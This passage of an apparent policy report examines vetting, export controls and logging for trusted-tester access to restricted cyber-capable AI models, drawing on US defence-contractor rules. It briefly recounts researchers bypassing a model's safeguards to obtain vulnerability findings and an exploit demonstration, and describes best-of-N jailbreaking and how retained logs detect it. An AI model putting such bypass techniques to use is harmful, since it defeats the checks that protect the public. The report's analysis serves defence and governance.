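The rules are less clear about contract staff. The two upper tiers are limited to the named team, using company accounts and devices, but many companies give contractors a company email address and laptop. Anthropic also asks in-house red teams only for the team's name, its lead and an approximate headcount. A partner could therefore add a contractor who arrived last week, and this would look like ordinary staff turnover to Anthropic.

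The background check these tiers require is loosely defined too. Anthropic's program page doesn't specify what the check should cover, how recent it should be or who should do it, so a staffing firm's quick search of criminal records might be enough. Defense Access requires no background check.

Anthropic advises partners to keep Specialized Access for the small group whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, to give Defense Access to the rest of the security team and others who do security work, and to give everyone else no grant. A partner that follows this advice will have few contractors in the top tier, but its administrators still choose who gets each tier.

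OpenAI's ban on sharing Daybreak with third parties raises the same doubt about whether a temporary tester who works under the customer's direction is a third party or part of the customer's own team. A cautious customer would ask OpenAI for a written answer before assigning the tester a seat.

### How the US government clears a contractor

Governments have long had to let private companies handle secrets. The US rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2024), which is in the Code of Federal Regulations and is usually called Part 117. Jones's *NISPOM in 2026* explains that the manual became a regulation with the force of law in February 2021, and that assessors from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency check whether companies comply.

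Suppose an aircraft maker with a classified contract wants a small software firm to work on part of a radar system. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. **Sponsorship.** The software firm can't apply for clearance by itself. A government agency or a company that already has clearance must sponsor it and show that it needs classified information for a real contract.
2. **Facility clearance.** The government decides whether the firm as an organisation may have access. The firm appoints a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats, and both need personal clearances, as does the senior manager in charge.
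3. **Foreign ownership review.** The firm discloses its foreign owners, debts and income. If a foreign interest could influence how the firm handles secrets, the government can require safeguards, such as a board of approved US citizens, or refuse clearance.
4. **Personal clearance.** The government investigates each employee who needs access and keeps checking them afterwards.
5. **Need to know.** A clearance makes someone eligible, but whoever holds a document must still decide that the person needs it for their assigned work.
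6. **Written instructions.** The aircraft maker attaches a DD Form 254 to the subcontract. This form sets out the level of classified information involved, where the firm may keep it and which guidance to follow in protecting it.
7. **Briefing.** Each employee receives security training and signs a non-disclosure agreement with the government before seeing anything classified.

If the software firm hires a subcontractor of its own, it must confirm that company's clearance and issue another DD Form 254. The duties therefore pass to each company that receives the information.

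The firm's continuing duties include running an insider-threat program that combines warning signs different departments might otherwise not share, such as a disciplinary record and unusual downloads. The firm must also report suspicious contacts, lost material and "adverse information" about cleared employees. Federal regulations define that term to include anything suggesting that an employee's ability to protect secrets "may be impaired", so the firm doesn't need proof of wrongdoing before it reports. When an employee leaves or loses clearance, the firm debriefs them and reminds them that their duty of secrecy continues.

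Part 117 defines access as the "ability and opportunity" to learn classified information, so a person who could open a file has access even if they never do. Anthropic applies the same principle when it counts every console administrator towards a partner's user cap.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) sets further requirements for access to classified cryptographic information: US citizenship, a final eligibility decision, a valid need to know, a special briefing and the employee's acknowledgement that they have received access. A trusted-tester program could easily adopt the acknowledgement, since it takes a minute to sign and nobody who has signed it can later say they didn't know the account was unusual.

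### Self-assessment for unclassified defence data

Many more companies hold defence information that is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings. The rules for these companies are a closer comparison for trusted-tester programs, because the companies largely vouch for their own security.

The main contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012 in the Defense Department's purchasing rules, requires a contractor to meet 110 security requirements and to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The contractor must also save images of the affected systems for at least 90 days for investigators to examine. It must include the clause in its contract with any subcontractor that handles the protected information. A subcontractor reports an incident directly to the department and gives the incident number to the company above it, so that company can't withhold the report for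 fear of losing business.

GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, puts the number of defence companies at about 200,000, roughly three-quarters of them small. It recounts that the department's Inspector General found in 2019 that companies weren't consistently meeting the requirements they had accepted. In response, the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which adds checks on whether companies meet the existing rules:

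| Level | Information | Planned check | In force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information not meant for the public | Self-assessment every year against 15 requirements | The same |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | Assessment every three years against 110 requirements, by an outside firm if the data are defence-related | Self-assessment every three years, confirmed every year |
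| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | Government assessment every three years, with 24 extra requirements | Not in force |

The first phase of CMMC, with self-assessments and some government-led checks, began on 10 November 2025 and remains in effect. The second phase would have added outside assessments a year later, but the department suspended it on 13 July 2026, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC* (the department adopted that name in 2025). The 72-hour reporting duty still applies. TrustedSec's *CMMC Is Not Cancelled* argues that companies shouldn't demand outside audits from their subcontractors when the government no longer demands them from the main contractor.

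#### Why the outside checks stopped

One problem was a shortage of outside assessors. Experts thought that the department needed thousands and had only about 100, as Host reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026). According to GovEvents' *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC*, as many as 70,000 companies might need an outside assessment. On a three-year cycle, that would be about 23,000 assessments a year, or about 230 per assessor, nearly one every working day.

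The other problem was cost, which the department had estimated at between $4,042 and $117,768 per assessment, depending on the type. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, cites a Small Business Administration estimate that certification could cost a small firm about $593,800. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, more than half of which supported the pause.

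However, some of that cost comes from the security itself. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes internal summaries of 997 responses, in which companies often complained about software licences, specialised systems and paperwork. The existing clause had required much of this work for years. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the halt was partly a response to companies struggling to meet the old standards. If so, the pause removed outside checks just as companies were admitting how hard the requirements were to meet, which is a reason to trust their self-assessments less.

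Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems lists clearer guidance for assessors and a narrower restart of the second phase among the options, but DoD hadn't approved any of them by then.

### How far to trust an attestation

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, shows how inaccurate a self-assessment can be. According to the US Justice Department, the company gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company didn't correct the official record until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. In 2025, it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

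Larger companies have settled similar allegations. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, agreed to pay $9 million in 2022. In 2025, the weapons maker Raytheon and a company that had bought one of its businesses agreed to pay $8.4 million. A settlement isn't a court's finding that a company lied. A handful of cases also can't be used to estimate how many attestations are false, since investigators hear about only some of the false ones.

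Whistleblowers started all three cases by suing under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens bring a claim on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The MORSECORP whistleblower received $851,000. The law therefore gives employees a strong reason to report a false attestation, and a company can't easily hide one from the engineers who run its systems.

A partner that makes a false attestation to Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't normally be liable under the False Claims Act, as a government contractor can be, because the Act protects government money. The developer can remove the partner and perhaps claim damages for breach, but only if it discovers that the attestation was false. A confidential reporting line with a reward would partly make up for this, at little cost.

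Attestations about background checks also have a poor record. In 2014 the Justice Department accused USIS, a company that investigated applicants for US security clearances, of submitting at least 665,000 investigations without reviewing them properly. USIS gave up at least $30 million in payments to settle the case. The government had trouble making sure its own contractor did the work, so an AI developer should expect some of its partners' checks to be superficial.

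An attestation is still better than nothing, because it makes someone at the partner read the requirements and gives the developer clear grounds for removal if the statement turns out to be false. It is most believable when the fact is simple and lasting, such as whether the company owns its testers' laptops, and less so when the fact changes from week to week. Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, criticised even third-party CMMC assessments for covering only one point in time.

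### Cleared contractors who broke the rules

Some serious leaks have come from people with full government clearances. Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance and worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton when he copied a large number of National Security Agency documents in 2013. According to an agency memo to Congress, a colleague entered his own password at Snowden's computer to let Snowden use his credentials, and Snowden captured the password. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. The memo's account resembles the case of an employee who lends a friend a login.

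Harold Martin took secret documents home for about two decades while working for at least seven contractors. He was sentenced to nine years in prison in 2019. His employers and the government had many chances to notice, and his clearance probably made people less suspicious of him.

In 2013, Aaron Alexis killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. He had a secret clearance and worked for The Experts, a subcontractor of Hewlett-Packard's services business. A Navy investigation found that The Experts had learned of disturbing behaviour by Alexis weeks earlier and briefly withdrawn his access, but hadn't reported the behaviour to the government, although the rules required the subcontractor to do so.

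Vetting may still be useful despite these cases, because nobody can count the people it kept out. But a background check looks mainly at a person's past. It can find a fraud conviction but is unlikely to detect a willingness to help a friend, or a grievance that develops after the person starts work. A developer shouldn't relax its monitoring of testers because they have passed a check.

### What a trusted-tester program could borrow

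Named sponsors would be easy to introduce. For each contractor with access to the model, the partner would name an employee to explain why the contractor needs it and confirm every few months that the need remains. Anthropic similarly asks for a named company officer when a partner sells a managed service. A sponsor would give the developer someone to call about unusual activity on a contractor's account.

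For security purposes, Part 117 also treats a self-employed consultant as an employee of the company that uses them, and the consultant and the company both sign a statement of their duties. Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt the same rule so that partners don't have to guess whether a temporary tester is a third party.

The need-to-know rule suits trusted-tester programs because a developer can enforce it in software. A partner with several testing projects could give each contractor access to the model only while their project runs. Findings are harder to restrict, since a contractor with access to a shared folder may read exploits from projects they never joined.

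Flow-down and prompt reporting should apply to vendors as well as partners. The 72-hour deadline suits a detailed incident report, but it is too slow for a first warning, because someone with a stolen login could make extensive use of a hazardous model in three days. A contract could require a brief notice as soon as anyone suspects that a login has leaked, and allow 72 hours for the detailed report. As in the defence clause, a subcontractor should be able to send the notice directly to the developer.

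Outside checks on a random sample of partners would make attestations more credible without creating a shortage of inspectors like the shortage of CMMC assessors. If a developer inspects a fifth of its partners at random each year, each partner has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of being inspected at least once within three years. A program with 200 partners would need 40 inspections a year, which is manageable. Inspectors could skip whatever the developer's software already checks, such as whether a workspace allows API keys, and look instead at background-check records and at who really uses each laptop.

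Government clearances would be too slow for trusted-tester programs. They often take months, and Anthropic released several versions of Mythos between April and November 2026. By the time a tester was cleared, open-weight models might have matched the version they were waiting for. For the most dangerous tiers, a developer could accept a tester's existing clearance as evidence of trustworthiness, but requiring one would exclude many of the best testers.

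Part 117 generally limits clearances to US citizens. A similar rule would not work for Project Glasswing, whose partners operate in more than 15 countries, although export law may restrict some foreign staff anyway. An inspection that costs as much as a CMMC assessment could exceed a small testing firm's entire security budget, so the developer should pay for the inspections it orders. The developer can afford them, and an inspector paid by the partner has a reason to be lenient.

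### A bank's tester from a staffing firm

A bank whose in-house red team has Red Team Access from Anthropic might bring in an extra tester for six months through a staffing firm. The tester would work under the bank's team lead, using a laptop and user account provided by the bank.

Anthropic's instruction that an outside testing firm should apply for itself doesn't fit this case well, because the staffing firm only supplies people and probably has no accreditation or testing record to show. The sensible reading is that the tester joins the bank's own team, provided the bank meets the tier's requirements for that tester. The published rules don't say so directly, so the bank should get Anthropic's agreement in writing.

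Four agreements would then need to cover the tester:

| Agreement | Duties it should contain |
|---|---|
| Developer and bank | The bank names the tester and a sponsor, meets a stated standard for background checks, passes its security duties down, reports suspected misuse at once and lets the developer inspect a sample of its records |
| Bank and staffing firm | The firm completes the check before the placement and shows the bank the evidence. It sends no substitute without approval, reports any new concern or resignation the same day, and binds any second agency to the same terms |
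| Staffing firm and tester | The tester agrees to the check and to the bank seeing the result, follows the bank's security rules and may report problems directly to the bank |
| Bank and tester | The tester uses the model only for assigned tests, shares neither the login nor the findings, reports a lost key immediately, and returns all equipment and attends a debriefing at the end |

Companies could easily forget the agreement between the bank and the tester, because the staffing firm employs the tester and already has a contract with each of them. Without that direct agreement, the bank may have to rely on the staffing firm to enforce the tester's promise about a model the firm has never seen. The classified system avoids this problem by having each person sign a non-disclosure agreement directly with the government.

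Briefings can be missed in the same way, because the bank and the staffing firm may each assume that the other gave one. Under Part 117, a temporary-help firm must ensure that its cleared workers get the required briefings, although either company may give them. For a hazardous model, the bank should give the briefing, since it knows which systems the tester may attack, and the staffing firm should get written confirmation before the tester's first day.

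The notice of resignation matters because the staffing firm may learn that a tester is leaving before the bank does. If the tester resigns to the firm on a Friday evening and the firm tells the bank the following Wednesday, the bank's administrator has no reason to remove the seat until then. When the firm sends a substitute, it may regard two testers with the same certificate as interchangeable, but the bank has to give the new one a separate account, check and briefing, and must not pass on the first tester's hardware key.

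## Nationality and location: what export controls require

If the bank's temporary tester is a Canadian citizen on a US work visa, the bank also has to consider export controls, which are rules on sending goods, software and technical know-how to foreign countries or foreign people. Until June 2026, companies had little reason to apply these rules to someone who only typed prompts into a model on a US server. Then the US government used them to bar foreign nationals from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

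### What counts as an export

Most US rules on dual-use exports are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). They cover four kinds of transfer:

- An *export* is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, according to BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*. An email can be an export.
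- A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.
- A *re-export* sends a controlled item from one foreign country to another. BIS also counts a deemed re-export, in which someone abroad releases technology to a person from a third country.
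- An *in-country transfer* changes the user or the use of an item within one foreign country, as when a London company passes software to another London company.

"Technology" here means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, roughly as BIS's *Emerging Technologies* defines it. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, technology can be released when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or through a conversation, even if no file is transferred.

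The deemed export rule exempts US citizens, green-card holders and "protected individuals", a group that includes refugees, as University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains. A program therefore needs to know both who a tester is and where they are. If a US company holds controlled technology, the EAR would treat these four people differently:

| Who receives the technology | Where | How the EAR treats it |
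|---|---|---|
| A green-card holder | Texas | Not an export |
| A Canadian on a work visa | Texas | Deemed export to Canada |
| A US citizen | London | Export to the UK |
| An Indian citizen, from a British colleague | London | Deemed re-export to India |

Most exports don't need a licence. Whether an export needs one normally depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

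Software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely generally counts as "published", and BIS excludes published software from its export regulations. This exclusion may cover an open-weight model, but it doesn't cover a model that a developer shares with only a few vetted partners.

### How a technology control plan works

A technology control plan is a written plan for keeping controlled work away from foreign nationals who don't have a licence for it. Defence companies and universities have used such plans for decades. Suppose a university laboratory receives controlled design software for a project, and some of its doctoral students are foreign nationals. The plan would usually work like this:

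1. **Inventory.** The laboratory lists each controlled item, its export classification and every place where someone could see it.
2. **Screening.** The export office checks the citizenship and residency of everyone on the project. It also checks their names against government lists of restricted people and organisations.
3. **Separation.** The laboratory puts the work in a locked room and gives the approved team separate accounts and folders.
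4. **Training.** Each team member learns the rules and signs the plan.
5. **Records.** The university keeps its licences, visitor logs and screening results, generally for five years.
6. **Disclosure.** If an unlicensed person sees the software, the university investigates and can report the violation to BIS voluntarily, which usually reduces any penalty.

If a student needs the software, the university has to apply for a licence, and BIS can require a control plan as a condition of the licence.

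Universities avoid much of this work because the EAR exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. They can lose the exemption if they agree to keep results secret. A university in a trusted-tester program might agree to withhold details of a flaw until the software's owner fixes it. Any controlled technology in those details could then be subject to the EAR until the restriction ends.

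For a hosted model, the hardest step is listing every tool that can reach it. Restricting physical access to a room does little when the model is on the developer's server and its answers can end up in a shared ticket. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to look for all tools that can reach a restricted model, including coding tools, autonomous agents and systems that choose a model automatically. A foreign engineer who never opens the model might still use a tool that sends it a request.

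Separation can also fail when an eligible person acts on behalf of an ineligible one. The Pentagon required people who handled its sensitive cloud data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft complied by having US-based "digital escorts" carry out instructions from engineers in China. Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, report that Microsoft did this for nearly a decade and that top Pentagon officials said they hadn't known. Congress has since banned the practice. An approved tester who enters questions for an ineligible friend creates the same problem.

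### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government then learned of the researchers' report.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific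 details of the security concern.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including US citizens. It seems to have had no other option that evening for Fable, which it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Mythos 5 had only a small number of vetted partners, but Anthropic had vetted them as organisations and did not know which of their employees were foreign.

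The reported bypass was also a poor reason to cut off the Mythos partners. It concerned Fable's safeguards, and the partners already had a version with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government may have had concerns it didn't disclose. But if the tests are right, the order did not keep this ability from anyone.

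On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It didn't address Fable 5. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The government had first restricted access by nationality, but access to Mythos 5 now depended on whether a person's organisation was approved. Americans at companies that weren't on the list still couldn't use the model, even though Canadians at approved US companies could.

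The same day, OpenAI released its own new models to a small group at the government's request. It described the group as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" (Mayer Brown quotes this passage without naming the company). OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release. It had received no public order like Anthropic's, so the government could evidently influence who got a new model without using export law.

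The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick confirmed the change on X, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

Neither Anthropic nor Lutnick publicly listed any conditions for lifting the controls. That day, Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It promised government testers earlier access to important new models, fast warnings about serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry standard. The timing suggests that these changes helped to get the controls lifted, but Anthropic presented them as commitments, not as terms of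 a deal.

Lifting the controls did not immediately restore Mythos 5 to every partner. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to the remaining Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. Those partners were waiting for the government's agreement even though a licence was no longer required.

### Whether the order was lawful

The government has never published a full defence of the order, but its letter cited ECRA section 4817 and EAR section 744.22. To justify the order under those provisions, it would have to establish three claims:

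1. A hosted AI model is technology that Commerce can control.
2. Commerce can treat remote use of the model as a release of that technology.
3. The two provisions let Commerce require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

Each claim is disputed, and the order needs all three.

#### A model as controlled technology

Mayer Brown writes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled some weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from at least 1996, so it can't have been written with today's AI models in mind.

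A more basic problem is that technology must be necessary to develop, produce or use something, and the letter didn't identify what. The government could argue that a hazardous model supplies the information needed to build attack software. This argument has some support, because US export rules already control some technology for developing "intrusion software". But those rules exclude information that people share to disclose and fix flaws, which is the main work of Glasswing partners. The argument would also justify controlling only the exploits the model writes, not its help with a website.

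#### Remote use as a release

A partner that uses Mythos through Anthropic's servers receives the model's answers but not its weights or code. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June.

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) limits that position to cases where foreign users can't download the software and don't receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. The last condition gives the government its best argument. A spreadsheet program hosted online only processes what the user types in, but a hazardous model can produce a method of attack that the user didn't know. If that method is controlled technology, sending it to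 a foreign user could be an ordinary export. This argument applies to particular answers and doesn't make every login a release.

Commerce took a different approach in November, when it acted on remote access to computing power. Its new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if a company knows that they will serve a data centre selling large amounts of computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or have a parent headquartered, in Macau or in a listed group of countries that includes China. That part of the rule treats the shipment of the chip as the export, not the customer's login. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. The rule doesn't settle whether using a hosted model is a release.

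#### Power over every foreign person

ECRA section 4817 lets Commerce control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce can impose an interim control by telling a company that it needs a licence. But the section applies to technology the government has already identified through a set process, which must include a notice and comment period, according to the text on FindLaw. If the government never put AI models through that process, a challenger could argue that Commerce had no basis under the section for an interim control on them.

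EAR section 744.22 covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign intelligence services might well want these models, but it found no precedent for using that risk to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The government could argue that an intelligence service might obtain a login from a person in any country, but that includes Americans, whom the requirement would not cover.

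Commerce often uses the same method, a private "is-informed" letter, to require licences for sales to particular Chinese chip customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters normally apply to specific buyers, whereas the June order covered billions of people.

The claim about every foreign person looks weakest, but Commerce could avoid the problem next time by limiting an order to a few countries. The dispute over remote use matters more for trusted-tester programs, because they rely on hosted access.

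### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It had built its product on Fable 5, and its developers include Canadians working in Canada. The company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argues in its complaint that the order goes beyond ECRA and other statutes, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports. Anthropic isn't a party to the case.

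ECRA exempts Commerce from most of the usual law on challenging agencies. Legion therefore probably has to show that the department exceeded its powers, which is harder than showing that it acted unreasonably. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so it can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that Commerce might issue another short order and withdraw it before any court could rule. No ruling or dismissal appears to have been reported by early December.

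Congress could settle the dispute over remote use. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if that use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Its definition of remote access requires only that the user and the item be in different places, so it could cover a Canadian in Texas who uses a server in Virginia.

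The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee, where it remained in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. There appears to have been no vote since. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but limited, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency may already have. The bill also applies only to items already under US export jurisdiction, so it wouldn't decide whether a model falls under that jurisdiction.

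### What a program should prepare

A future order might come with no more warning than the June one did. The developer and its partners can prepare three things beforehand.

**Records of nationality and residency.** A driving licence proves identity but not citizenship, so ordinary identity checks aren't enough. The partner should record each tester's citizenship and any permanent residency, with the dates, because the deemed export rule depends on them. The developer doesn't need copies of passports, so the partner could keep the documents and send only a yes-or-no answer for each account. The developer's inspectors could then check a sample of the answers.

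Programs need a record of each tester's location as well as their nationality. An IP allowlist can't provide this record, because a tester on a business trip may use the company's VPN from abroad. The partner could require testers to report foreign travel, and could suspend their access until it has checked the rules for that country.

A developer can put foreign nationals in a separate access group that it can switch off without affecting other testers. Suppose a red team has 75 members, of whom 15 are foreign nationals. If the developer can only turn access on or off for the whole organisation, an order against foreign nationals stops all 75. With separate groups, the other 60 can keep working. The groups should normally have the same access, and the developer should treat them differently only when a legal order requires it, so that the precaution does not lead to everyday segregation.

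Automated programs also need a group. A service account has no nationality, so the partner should record who can start each program and who reads its results. The partner should also check fallback settings and alternative model names, as Greenberg Traurig recommends, because a tool that can't reach one restricted model might automatically switch to another.

The June letter went to Anthropic, so Anthropic would presumably have had to apply for any licence, but only the partners could supply their employees' details. A draft licence application could list the testers, their countries, their work and the security measures that protect the model. The technology control plan could serve as the security section.

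Even a well-prepared licence application might come too late to help, because Commerce's regulations allow up to 90 days for a decision and the June controls lasted 18 days. The partners that got Mythos 5 back early did so through an exemption, so developers should ask Commerce in advance how it would choose exempt organisations and what evidence it would want. A partner also needs a substitute model in the meantime and a record of when it stopped using the restricted one.

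### Discrimination, privacy and partners abroad

Collecting nationality can itself break the law. US law prohibits employers from discriminating against protected workers by citizenship status in hiring and firing, and separately prohibits discrimination by national origin. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* shows that the export rules exempt people whom the discrimination statute protects, so a partner that restricts a job to US citizens "because of export controls" usually goes further than those controls require.

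In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims, including that it required green-card holders to show a foreign passport before it would hire them. The department advises employers to keep export-control checks separate from checks on whether a new employee may work in the United States.

The discrimination statute allows citizenship rules that another law or a government order requires. A company that removed foreign testers in June could cite the order in its defence, but one that excludes them today in case another order comes has a much weaker defence. This is another reason to record nationality without acting on it.

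Privacy law creates a different problem for partners in Europe. An EU employer needs a legal ground to collect its employees' nationality and send it to a US company. A US export order doesn't count as a legal obligation under EU data protection law, so the employer would need another ground and would have to show that it collects no more than it needs. Keeping the documents with the partner helps too, although even a yes-or-no answer about an employee is personal data.

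Foreign partners also object to the uncertainty. The June order cut off the UK AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models, so an allied government could no longer look for the kind of weakness that had worried the US government. Some critics thought the order contradicted the rest of US policy. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who noted that the same administration favoured selling advanced chips to China. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would push Chinese-born researchers at US laboratories to return to China.

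Others, including the security researcher Peter Girnus, thought Anthropic had invited the order. Girnus argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. He has a point, since a company that limits access to a model because it is too dangerous for the public should expect officials to ask which foreigners are using it. But nationality is a crude measure of danger. Edward Snowden and Harold Martin would both have passed a citizenship check, and a foreign maintainer may be the only person able to repair a flaw in software that American hospitals use.

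The June exemption protected foreign employees of approved US organisations sooner than it protected foreign organisations. A British bank or a German software project can't change its nationality to keep its access. A developer that wants foreign partners to rely on its model should agree with Commerce in advance which of them could stay connected during another order, and tell the others before they build their security work around the model.

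## Logs: who records what testers do, and who may read it

A partner would need logs to prove when its foreign testers stopped using a model, and a developer would need them to investigate a suspected stolen login. Developers, partners and cloud companies each keep part of the record, so neither the partner nor the developer is likely to have all of it. The part with the most detail about an attacker's work also contains flaws the partners have not yet fixed, so partners have good reason to object to anyone else keeping it.

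### Three kinds of log

An *identity log* records who logged in, from which device and network address, and when. For an unattended program, it names the service account. A *content log* holds the prompts and the model's outputs. An *administrative log* records changes to access, such as who gave a tester a seat or assigned a grant to another workspace. They help with different failures:

| Failure | Identity log | Content log | Administrative log |
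|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider uses a tester's access | Unfamiliar device or address | Requests unlike the tester's usual work | A seat nobody can explain |
| A tester exceeds the permitted work | Little | Targets or tasks outside the approved purpose | A grant assigned to a customer-facing workspace |
| An exploit spreads beyond the partner | Who was logged in when the model wrote it | The exploit, but not where it went | Little |
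| A rival trains on the outputs | Many accounts at one address | Bulk requests and attempts to extract reasoning | A burst of new accounts |

A thief who copies the weights from a server does not use a tester's account, so the developer has to monitor the server to detect the theft.

The group in the Mythos Preview leak reportedly asked the model only for websites, so a log of who used the model would have been more useful than a log of their exchanges with it, unless the vendors shared accounts.

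When a partner uses Anthropic's service directly, Anthropic normally holds the content log. Anthropic also keeps an Activity Feed for six years, according to its *API and data retention*. Customers can read the feed through the Compliance API, which doesn't include prompts or responses for the developer platform. A partner with single sign-on has its own login records, which may be the only ones that identify the laptop a tester used.

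A cloud provider usually checks its customers' logins, so it holds the identity log for traffic that passes through it, and often the content log too. A vendor that runs its own login system holds similar logs. The reported Mythos access ran through a vendor's environment, so Anthropic may have had to ask the vendor who had logged in. Partners can also keep their own copies of the content. Google Cloud, for example, lets customers save requests and responses to their own database.

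### What Anthropic and OpenAI keep

Many large companies buy AI services with zero data retention, meaning the developer doesn't store their prompts and outputs. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this by default for its most capable models. It now keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days for all "Covered Models", which include every version of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let it store and review this material under a clause that "supersedes any modified retention commitments" it has made, including zero data retention. A company can still have zero retention in some workspaces, but calls to a Covered Model from those workspaces return an error.

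Anthropic retains data because some attacks are visible only across many requests, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. A system that checks each request without keeping a record can't detect the pattern.

Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and it deletes the rest after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

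Keeping unflagged requests for thirty days would have covered the Mythos leak, which became public two weeks after the access reportedly began. It would be too short for an intruder who went undetected for three months, because only the last month of those requests would remain. The Activity Feed would still cover the whole period, but investigators can't tell from a list of logins what the intruder asked the model to do.

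The Cyber Verification Program requires retention from everyone enrolled, except that an organisation with an existing exemption for Fable or Mythos can use all the program's models with zero retention for internal work. Anthropic lets eligible members with such an arrangement keep it for Mythos 5.2 until a replacement is ready. Some of the people subject to the fewest safeguards may therefore also leave the fewest records. Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results under these arrangements, so it would know that a classifier had flagged something.

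Similarly, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Customers need its approval for zero retention, and a Daybreak partner must apply for that separately. OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's zero retention on particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that a classifier has flagged. OpenAI promises to warn the customer in writing first, but if the suspect is one of the customer's own administrators, the warning may reach them too.

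### Access through a cloud provider

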